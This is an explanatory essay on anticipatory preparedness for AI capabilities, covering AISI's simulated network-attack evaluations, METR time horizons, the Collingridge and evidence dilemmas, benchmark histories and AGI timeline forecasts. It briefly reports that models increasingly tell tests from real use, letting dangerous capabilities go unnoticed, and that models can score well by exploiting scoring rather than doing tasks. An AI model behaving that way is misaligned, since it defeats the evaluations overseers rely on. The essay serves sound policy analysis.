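# Preparing for future AI capabilities beyond present limitations

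## Present limits, future capabilities and the time needed to prepare

Preparing for future AI capabilities, which can be called anticipatory preparedness, means taking protective measures before AI systems can do what those measures guard against. A capability here is something a system can do when people give it suitable tools, instructions and computing power. The subject is contested because today's systems still fail at many tasks, including some simple ones, but newer systems have often succeeded where older ones failed. The measures include reporting duties for developers, promises to add safeguards once a test finds a certain capability, emergency plans and ordinary computer security.

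Two test results from early 2026 show the difficulty on a small scale. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance, and AISI estimates that people would need about 20 hours to complete them. Claude Opus 4.6, which the company Anthropic released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, averaged 22 steps and took over the whole network in 3 of its 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

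An attack that stalls at step 16 of 32 does not give anyone control of the network, so the harm depends on complete runs, not on the average. A policymaker who had seen only the first result, an average of 16 steps, could therefore have misjudged how close the danger was. The improvement was also more uneven than the averages show. If three of the ten Mythos Preview runs reached step 32 and all ten averaged 22, the other seven averaged about 18, hardly better than Opus 4.6.

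The score also depended on how many tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) the models could use. AISI allowed up to 100 million per attempt and found that the models kept making progress as the limit rose. Opus 4.6 completed sixteen steps within that limit, and its score could change with a different one.

It is also easy to read too much into the second result, because the simulated network had no active defenders and none of the defensive software that many real networks run, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems to which someone had already gained access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model also failed on another simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial equipment. But in May AISI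 reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of the same model had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10.

### Predicting a capability and preparing for it

In February 2026 nobody had a sound basis for saying that a model would finish the attack by April. AISI, which was closer to the data than almost anyone, had just revised its estimate of how fast such skills were growing, and Mythos Preview exceeded even the revised estimate. But preparing for a capability requires less knowledge than predicting when it will arrive. A policymaker needs to know that the capability is plausible, that it would do serious harm, and how long the protective measures would take.

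A measure's lead time is the time between the decision to adopt it and the day it works. For example, a government might want inspectors who can check how well AI developers guard their most capable models. If it needs six months to secure money and legal powers, six more to recruit, and a year to train the recruits, the first competent inspection comes two years after the decision. If the first convincing sign of danger appears nine months before the danger itself, a government that waits for the sign gets its inspectors fifteen months late. In general, a measure with lead time L that has to work by date T needs a decision by T − L, and waiting for evidence is safe only if the evidence comes before then.

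The mismatch in that example is real, although the numbers are invented. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, observes that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major laws usually take years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. Mythos Preview, for example, came about two months after Opus 4.6.

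Some preparations take much longer than others, which makes the policymaker's question easier than it looks. After testing Mythos Preview, AISI advised organisations to install security updates regularly, control access strictly and keep full logs. Organisations can start on these measures within days, and they also help against human attackers. Inspectors and laws take longer to put in place. The attack's stalling at step 16 was not a good reason to delay them, though by itself it did not show that they were worth their cost.

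Some measures also work only for a limited time. Developers of open-weight models publish the numerical parameters that make up a model, and nobody can recall the copies. AISI found that one such model performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks and about as well as an earlier model, Opus 4.5, on the longer simulated attacks. It was therefore four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025. Safeguards such as vetting users, which work only while a few companies control access to the strongest models, may therefore give defenders months rather than years.

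Scholars of technology policy call this kind of preparation anticipatory governance. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, reviews work on responsible innovation in which anticipation means exploring possibilities, including unintended effects, rather than making predictions. The aim is to consider several futures and remain able to adapt in each. Genus and Stirling complain that this literature contains little about power. Those who already profit from a technology are well placed to choose which futures are explored. The complaint has some force for AI, since the companies that build the models also hold much of the information about them.

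### Two yardsticks and what they leave out

METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, devised the time horizon, the measure that now turns up most often in arguments about the speed of AI progress. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in a human expert's working time, at which METR would expect the model to succeed half the time. To find it, researchers record or estimate how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

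p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the value of t at which p is one half. Requiring a higher success rate gives a shorter horizon. In early measurements, the horizon at 80% success was about a fifth of the horizon at 50%.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI system can complete, by how long they take a person. It is often mistaken for the length of time the system can work on its own, but a model may need far less time than a person for the same task. The figure also holds only for tasks like those in the test. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR found that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. Models also do much worse on "messy"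 tasks without a clear structure, which are common in paid work. The human times are uncertain too, because METR's testers know less about a task than someone who does that job every day and so probably take longer.

One of the original study's main authors, writing for METR (2026), thinks that many readers overstate the precision of the results. The problem grows as models approach the top of the task set, where they fail few tasks. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), choices in the analysis then matter more, and correcting a single modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

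The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a broader measure. The research group Epoch AI combines a model's results on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, into one score to compare models tested on different benchmarks. But the combined score has no natural unit. A policymaker cannot tell from a ten-point gain which new tasks a model can do, whereas a two-hour gain in time horizon gives at least some indication of the work it can do.

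A single number also doesn't show how uneven AI systems are. Bengio and colleagues call their abilities "jagged" because leading systems answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science, yet struggle to count the objects in a picture or to recover from a basic error in a long piece of work. They also describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. An index made of benchmarks has the same problem. Both yardsticks are good for following a trend, but the policymaker could not have used either in February to predict whether the next model would finish The Last Ones. AISI had to run the attack to find out.

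### The dilemma of control

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the policymaker's problem before modern AI, in his book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people have to know what those effects are and be able to change the technology. Collingridge argued that they can seldom do both at once. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to justify changing it, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

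Croy (1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 engineers and lawmakers could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Today everyone can see the effects, but change is hard because so many other technologies now depend on the car. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a later law review article, also stresses a political obstacle, which is that by the time the risks are clear, some groups have an interest in keeping the technology.

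Collingridge thought that prediction was hopeless in the early years of a technology, and he advised people to make decisions whose mistakes show up quickly and cost little to undo. Croy objects that flexibility costs money and that someone has to decide how much to buy. Choosing a sensible amount takes at least a rough idea of what might go wrong, and how badly. In 1908, for example, nobody could have worked out the cost of monitoring a kind of pollution that nobody foresaw. Croy still does not give up on flexibility, arguing that prediction comes in degrees and that most technologies fall somewhere between complete ignorance and knowledge that arrives too late.

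The record since 1980 mostly supports Croy's milder view. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds many successes, especially when a new technology causes harm in familiar ways, such as through known pollutants. Risks were harder to manage when a technology's capabilities were diffuse, expansive and weakly defined.

General-purpose AI closely fits the description of the hard cases, but parts of the problem are easier. A model that attacks a network exploits weak points that people can also find and repair, so AISI could recommend updates and logging without knowing how the next model would work or when it would arrive. Collingridge's difficulty still applies almost in full to harms that don't occur through such familiar routes.

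### The evidence dilemma

Collingridge's car took decades to go from a novelty to something societies could not easily give up. AI models change within months, and the two *International AI Safety Reports* call the faster version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". Bengio (2025) writes in *International AI Safety Report* that because AI advances quickly and sometimes unexpectedly, policymakers will often have to weigh benefits and risks without a large body of scientific evidence. Measures taken early may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared, and a sudden leap in capabilities could even make it impossible to reduce the harm.

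Bengio, who chaired the group of 96 experts behind that report, ran into this problem before it was published. The experts finished writing on 5 December 2024. Before the report came out in January, OpenAI announced results for a new model, o3, including a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that Bengio and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach. He had to add a note at the front, in which he drew only cautious conclusions because there was no evidence yet about what o3 could do outside tests.

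In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues keep both sides of the dilemma and add to each. The risks of acting early now include harmful measures and ineffective ones that become entrenched. As an example of how a rule can become outdated, the report describes rules that use the computing power spent on training a model to decide which safety duties apply. Developers have since learned to improve results by using more computing power each time a model answers, which a limit on training does not capture.

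The 2025 statement emphasizes the speed and unpredictability of AI. The larger addition in the 2026 statement is that evidence about risks is slow to emerge and difficult to assess. Several of the causes do not go away with time. Companies keep much of what they know private. Models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. Even good evidence may not lead to action, because a company that delays a model for more testing can fall behind a less careful rival.

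If that is right, waiting is a poorer strategy than it seems, because some of the evidence will never be produced unless somebody requires it or pays for it. Gathering evidence is therefore a protective measure that itself takes time to prepare. Bengio and colleagues note that China, the European Union and the United States have begun to introduce such measures, including safety evaluations, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, but that these are too recent for anyone to know how useful they will be. Neither report recommends a policy, and people who accept the dilemma still disagree about which mistake would be worse.

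Anyone deciding under these conditions faces three questions. The first is what a failure such as the attack that stalled at step 16 shows about the systems of the next few years. The second is whether progress could speed up, above all through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems that then help build the next ones. If so, even a correct reading of past trends would give too little warning. The third is what governments and companies should do in the meantime, since some protections take years to build and the first two questions may still be open when they have to decide.

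## What a present limitation shows about future capability

Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps in AISI's simulated attack. It could have lacked a skill that its successor might acquire, or the test could have held it back, for example by allowing too few tokens. The methods behind such models could also have ruled out long attacks altogether, so that no successor of the same type would get much further. The question was settled within about two months, when the next model finished the attack under the same token limit. For most of today's failures, nobody has such an answer yet, so policymakers have to judge whether a failure is only a low score, an effect of the test's set-up, or a sign of a real barrier in the method or its inputs.

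### How long low scores lasted

Benchmarks give the clearest record of how long AI systems stay bad at something, because each has a release date and a series of scores. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, designs puzzles that people find easy and AI systems find hard. Its ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small game-like environments without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the aim by trying things. People can solve all of them. The best AI score at release was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). That score was a poor guide to what AI systems could do even four months later, when the foundation measured 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. On 3 September, it measured 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

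Models took longer to do well on the foundation's previous test, ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. When the test came out in March 2025, ordinary language models scored 0% and models trained to reason step by step scored in single digits. Eleven months later, in February 2026, Google reported a score of 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

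FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%. In September 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the set saturated. The two scores come from different versions of the exam. The original had 50 problems, and in June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version with 43, as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Some early models may therefore have lost marks for correct answers, but that could explain only a small part of the rise. Even if every correct answer to 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been marked wrong, a perfect solver would have scored 58%.

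These histories reflect a selection effect. People who design a benchmark choose tasks that current models fail, so a low score at launch is partly a result of that choice. The three tests also have answers that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Low scores may last much longer on such tasks.

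In November 2026, METR tested models on abilities that matter for automating AI research, including some that call for judgment (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports, and in another task models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models have nonetheless improved at designing tests. METR rated those of a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". This progress is slower and less clear than progress on ARC-AGI-3, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

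A high score can mislead as much as a low one. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, language models had outscored people on a reading comprehension test by 2018 but were still useless for most tasks. Their improvement shows that the barrier some people saw in the test did not exist, but it does not show that models can do the work the test was meant to represent.

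### Failures that come from the set-up

On the same day, the foundation recorded scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. Only the harness differed. A harness is the software around a model that passes it information, carries out its actions and decides what stays in view during a long task. The lower score came from a standard harness that is the same for every company's model, and the higher one from a harness that uses features OpenAI designed for managing what its model keeps in view. Software outside the model therefore accounted for the difference of 37.2 percentage points.

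The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure for comparing models. For someone preparing for harm, 99.9% is more relevant because attackers can build harnesses too, though a harness that suits puzzles of this kind may help much less on other tasks.

A success in a fair test shows that a system can do the task, but a failure shows only that it didn't do the task with that set-up. Testers try to reduce this problem. METR first runs a new model on a small set of practice tasks to choose a suitable harness and fix spurious failures. In the real test, it runs the model six times on each task and checks whether the model had enough tokens. It also looks for the opposite error, in which a model gets a good score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. These checks can catch some errors, but no amount of checking can rule out a better set-up.

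Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of language models, argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that much of the recent advance probably comes from added tools, such as programs that run and verify code, and not from larger models. He therefore sees no proof that more computing power will keep the trend going. If he is right, forecasts based on model size are less reliable. But a capability is just as real when a tool supplies part of it, and a new tool can arrive between model releases, when few people expect a jump.

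### Arguments that current methods face a barrier

Establishing that there is a barrier to a capability takes more than a list of failures, however long. It also requires showing that the capability needs a certain ingredient, that present methods cannot get enough of it, and that nothing else can replace it, which is the point most of the disagreement is about.

Data is the usual example of a present limitation. Developers trained language models on text written by people, and the supply of good text is finite. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) suggests that developers may get past this limit fairly smoothly by training models on data that the models generate themselves, in simulations and in the real world. The paper considers it equally possible that progress with current methods will run into natural limits by the end of the decade.

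With power, chips and money, the question is how much a shortage would slow things down. Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computers. Hardware delivers about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year, spending grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about 3:

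1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

The group rounds this down to tenfold growth a year. If a shortage of power or chips stopped the growth in spending, the other two factors would still multiply effective compute by 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 a year. If we assume that the time horizon grows as a fixed power of effective compute, its doubling time would lengthen by a factor of ln 11.25 / ln 4.5, or about 1.6. A doubling time of four months would become about six and a half, so the trend would slow but continue. The calculation also assumes that algorithms would improve just as fast without a growing supply of computers for experiments, which is open to doubt.

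*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Sevilla et al., Epoch AI, 2024) estimates that training runs about 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's would be feasible by 2030, though someone would still have to be willing to pay for them. It identifies power and chip production as the tightest limits.

A narrower argument concerns reinforcement learning. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimates that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, because reinforcement learning will by then take up a sizable share of computing budgets, and a large share cannot keep multiplying. This is a good barrier argument because it gives a cause and a date. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, but the forecast period runs through 2027.

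The inability to learn after training is the hardest barrier to test. A model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it. It can read notes from earlier work, but it doesn't build up skill over months in a job as an employee does. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, argued in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) that this makes models hard to use for much ordinary office work, however clever they are. A long time horizon would not refute this argument, because METR compares models with people who are also new to each task, which leaves out the experience that Patel considers essential. A model could reach a time horizon of several weeks and still be a poor replacement for someone who has held the job for a year. But many harmful tasks, such as breaking into an unfamiliar network, don't require a year of experience in the job.

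### Extending the time-horizon trend

If the time horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, its value after a time t is

H = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

where H₀ is the horizon at the start and d is the doubling time. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at about 12 hours. The doubling time depends on which years one looks at. METR (2026) gave 89 days for the period since 2024 in its post *Time Horizon 1.1*, and about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. Later readings by AISI and Anthropic come to about four months.

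| Doubling time | September 2026 | February 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 25 hours | 44 hours |
| 4 months | 40 hours | 96 hours |
| 89 days | 62 hours | 206 hours |

The values for February 2027 are about one, two and a half, and five working weeks of 40 hours. A model would succeed half the time at well-defined software tasks that take a skilled newcomer a week at the low end, and more than a month at the high end.

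The starting value is even less certain than the doubling time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, that interval alone gives a range of 42 to 528 hours for February 2027. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally. METR (2026) also found that leaving out the small public part of its task set lowers the model's horizon by 40%, to about 7 hours. In a one-year forecast, uncertainty about the starting value outweighs disagreement about the doubling time, but the doubling time begins to matter more after about twenty months.

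METR could not have checked any of the February values with its task set. To locate a model's horizon, testers need tasks that it fails as well as tasks that it completes, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) concluded that nobody could say whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. METR counts 31 of the set's 228 tasks as taking people eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only 5 of those, and the times for the rest are estimates. In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and every value in the table is above 16 hours. In June it gave three different values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and did not consider them robust.

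In November METR added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, and a working week is close to the table's 40 hours for that month, so the middle line's forecast was about right over those seven months. But the figure is second-hand, and the new tasks differ from those that gave Opus 4.6 its 12 hours. A confidence interval as wide as the one for Opus 4.6 would also cover all three September values.

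Epoch's index, the ECI, points to a similar pace. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives Epoch's estimate as 14 points a year since late 2024 and OpenAI's own version as 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the horizon at 80% success, so the two rates imply doubling times of about 4.3 and 3.7 months. This is weaker support than it looks, because the rule of thumb was derived from models that METR had already measured.

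A re-analysis from the autumn of 2026 helps to decide which features of the trend to trust. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied METR's assumptions about how long people need for each task. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but the horizons themselves could change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This makes sense, because doubling every human time would double all the horizons without changing their growth rate. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

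In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian found an error of this more serious type. He recomputed the horizons of 26 models without assuming that equal multiples of human time are equal steps in difficulty. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in 2023, and OpenAI's o1 had reached about 40 minutes by the end of 2024. Models crossed most of this easier range in those two years, so their progress looks faster on METR's chart than it was. The finding does not discount the gains since then, because above 30 minutes difficulty increases with task length much as METR assumed.

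### Reliability and work outside the tests

A 50% success rate is useless for many purposes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) cites METR figures that put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success but only 25 minutes for 80%. Marcus complains that there is no data for 95% or 99%. Fitting METR's curve to GPT-5's two values gives a rough estimate of about 4 minutes for 95% success and half a minute for 99%. These estimates extrapolate the curve well beyond where it is reliable, and METR says that measuring a 99% horizon properly would take many more tasks, and very short ones. But they suggest that a model that "can do two-hour tasks" may be far from one that people can leave alone for two hours.

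The gap between the task lengths that models can complete at 50% and 80% success may be mostly a delay. METR finds similar trends at both success rates, and GPT-5's two time horizons are about two and a half doublings apart, or ten months at a doubling time of four months. In Naam's version of METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview has an 80% horizon of about four hours in early 2026, well above GPT-5's 50% horizon from the previous August.

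How much reliability matters also depends on who uses the system. An accountant needs nearly every result to be correct, while an attacker who can tell at once whether an attempt has worked may just try again. But retries help less than the 50% figure suggests. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, which are the only tasks where trying again helps.

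Estimates of the length of task AI models can handle are much lower when based on real work than when based on METR's tests. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, used data from inside two AI companies to estimate models' 80% horizon, the length of task at which they succeed 80% of the time. After allowing for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, he got about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Projections from ECI scores and METR's tests were 41 and 33 times higher. Naam also says that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than he would expect from extending METR's trend.

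OpenAI's *Research acceleration* describes the same data quite differently. It reports that the share of research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed alone rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Both accounts can be right. Fitting METR's curve to those four percentages, with typical task lengths of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives a 50% horizon that rises from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, doubling roughly every five months. The 80% horizon barely moves, from about 13 minutes to about 16. Two groups of tasks are too few for precise figures, and OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over. Still, it is plausible that agents got much better at long tasks while something largely unrelated to length, such as unclear instructions, kept spoiling short ones.

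Success also varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. METR's tasks lack several of the difficulties of such work. Nathan Witkin lists them in *Against the METR graph*, drawing on METR's own paper: a computer can score every task, no task involves dealing with other people or AI systems, few require careful use of a scarce resource, and few penalize mistakes. Witkin concludes that the measure says almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace many workers. His conclusion is too strong, since the OpenAI data show AI improving on real tasks at close to the pace it improves on the tests. But METR's figures far overstate the level AI has reached at work.

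*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a similar gap between test results and practical help. Researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to do tasks in a biology laboratory either with language models or with the internet alone. The models of the time did well on written biology tests, which had raised fears that they could help untrained people do dangerous work. Of the participants with AI help, 5.2% completed the whole series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others. That is roughly four people against five, too few to show a difference in either direction. For a typical single task, the researchers estimated that AI help made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that AI did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers in the summer of 2025. It cannot rule out a moderate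 benefit, and nobody has published a similar trial with the models of 2026.

In software, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan summarized their work in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). This could happen if coding takes up 36% of the work behind a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast, while the rest (deciding what to build, testing, dealing with users) takes as long as before. The total time then falls to 1 − 0.36 + 0.36/2.8, or about 77% of what it was, which allows 30% more releases. Even infinitely fast coding would allow only about 56% more. The 36% share is chosen to fit the 30% increase, and other causes are possible, including people producing more code that nobody needed.

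This finding is a strong reason to expect slower economic effects than one would predict from the benchmarks. It is weaker evidence about misuse, because a person can break into a network without having customers.

### Testing the two inferences

Assuming that AI will keep failing at what it fails at now led to poor forecasts on every benchmark described here, and it can mislead even when the forecast is correct. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a reader replying to tdo's post took that figure as strong evidence against a forecast curve that reached four hours by the end of the year. The reader doubted that any model would reach four hours in 2025, and none did, but Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours a few months later. That delay would decide a bet on the date, but it hardly matters to a government that needs two years to train inspectors.

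Extrapolating from past progress has a better record on tests, but those who relied on it often got the speed wrong. In January 2026 Cotra extended METR's trend, added a little for possible acceleration, and expected a 50% time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By March she thought this was much too low, and GPT-6 Astra seems to have reached about 40 hours in September. Another group measured time horizons for models that must answer without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, it predicted that these horizons might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the new model's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. On real work, the error was in the opposite direction. Naam estimates that the original AI 2027 scenario, a well-known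 forecast of very rapid progress, overestimated the length of tasks that AI can now do inside the AI companies by a factor of more than 100.

Newer models are not better at everything. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by the blogger thezvi, describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) as able to solve extremely hard problems but bad at working out what the user wants, a problem that had seemed solved. The evidence is only one commentator's impression and mostly negative comments from users.

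Past data cannot show where a curve will bend. METR fits an exponential because it matched the results up to March 2025 better than a straight line or a steeper curve, and because growth showed no sign of slowing. Many technologies follow an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off. METR points out that when only the early part is known, tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimates of where the curve will level off. A rising trend is therefore a reason to expect more growth in the near future, as long as its causes continue, but it is a poor guide to the final level.

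A policymaker can still use such a trend. If nothing interrupts it, then over the two years it takes to train inspectors, the 50% horizon would grow about 13-fold with a doubling time of 196 days and 64-fold with a doubling time of four months. Even at the slower rate, the inspectors would start work on systems very different from the ones whose failures people discuss today.

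## What experts, forecasters and the public expect

Forecasters can account for factors that trend lines omit, such as a chip shortage or a new method, and can estimate when AI will gain capabilities that no benchmark measures. In 2026, their estimates for when very advanced AI would arrive ranged from 2027 to the end of the century. Some of that spread reflects disagreement about AI, and some arises because they were answering different questions.

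### The main forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. It puts the same questions to superforecasters, who predicted world politics unusually well in earlier tournaments, and to a sample of the American public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026 it asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people across most mental work. The institute defined AGI strictly, as a system on the market that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

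Panelists first estimated the chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The experts' median was 80%. Panelists then estimated the date, assuming that this happens. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median of 2050 for the experts, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and a median of 2047 for the superforecasters. Quoting 2050 without that assumption makes the experts sound surer than they were. Multiplying the experts' medians gives a rough overall chance of 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

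AI Impacts, a research project, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It published its fourth survey in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, long before any model finished AISI's simulated attack. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts invited people who had published at six leading AI venues, about 10% replied, and it analyzed 1,580 answers. Respondents put a 50% chance on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. The equivalent date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues.

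On 26 July 2026, Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, listed August 2028 for "weakly general AI", from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the first "general AI system", from about 1,900. Wesney (2026), in *Futures of Intelligence*, had recorded February 2028 and July 2033 a few months earlier, so the first date had moved six months later and the second nine months earlier. For the weak version, Metaculus requires a single system to pass a Turing test (convincing judges in conversation that it is human), a language test and a school mathematics exam, and to learn an old video game, *Montezuma's Revenge*. The forecast date for weakly general AI may therefore depend as much on when somebody runs this set of tests as on what AI can do. The stronger version also requires enough robotic skill to assemble a model car.

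The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind AI 2027. Its main milestone is the "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported in April that Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group added a simple method based on coding uplift, u, which is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. The method assumes that the part of u above 1 doubles at a steady rate:

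u(t) = 1 + (u₀ − 1) × 2^(t/d)

Kokotajlo estimated that AI already made programmers 2 times as fast, that the part of this multiplier above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a multiplier of 20. On these estimates, the part above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

The result depends heavily on today's uplift, which nobody knows well. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) mentions an average estimate of 4 from a survey of Anthropic's staff, who may well overestimate it, and a lower bound of about 1.04 from Kokotajlo. With the other two inputs unchanged, an uplift of 4 gives September 2027 and an uplift of 1.04 gives spring 2030.

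In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) went much further in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Their main reason was a new METR estimate that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. These forecasts assume that companies and governments don't deliberately slow development substantially.

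### Definitions and disagreement

| Milestone | Who answered, and when | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Kokotajlo, April 2026 | mid-2028 |
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus users, July 2026 | August 2028 |
| First general AI system | Metaculus users, July 2026 | October 2032 |
| Better and cheaper than people at every task | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2042 |
| Better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | The institute's experts, April–May 2026 | 2050 |
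| Every occupation automatable | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2098 |

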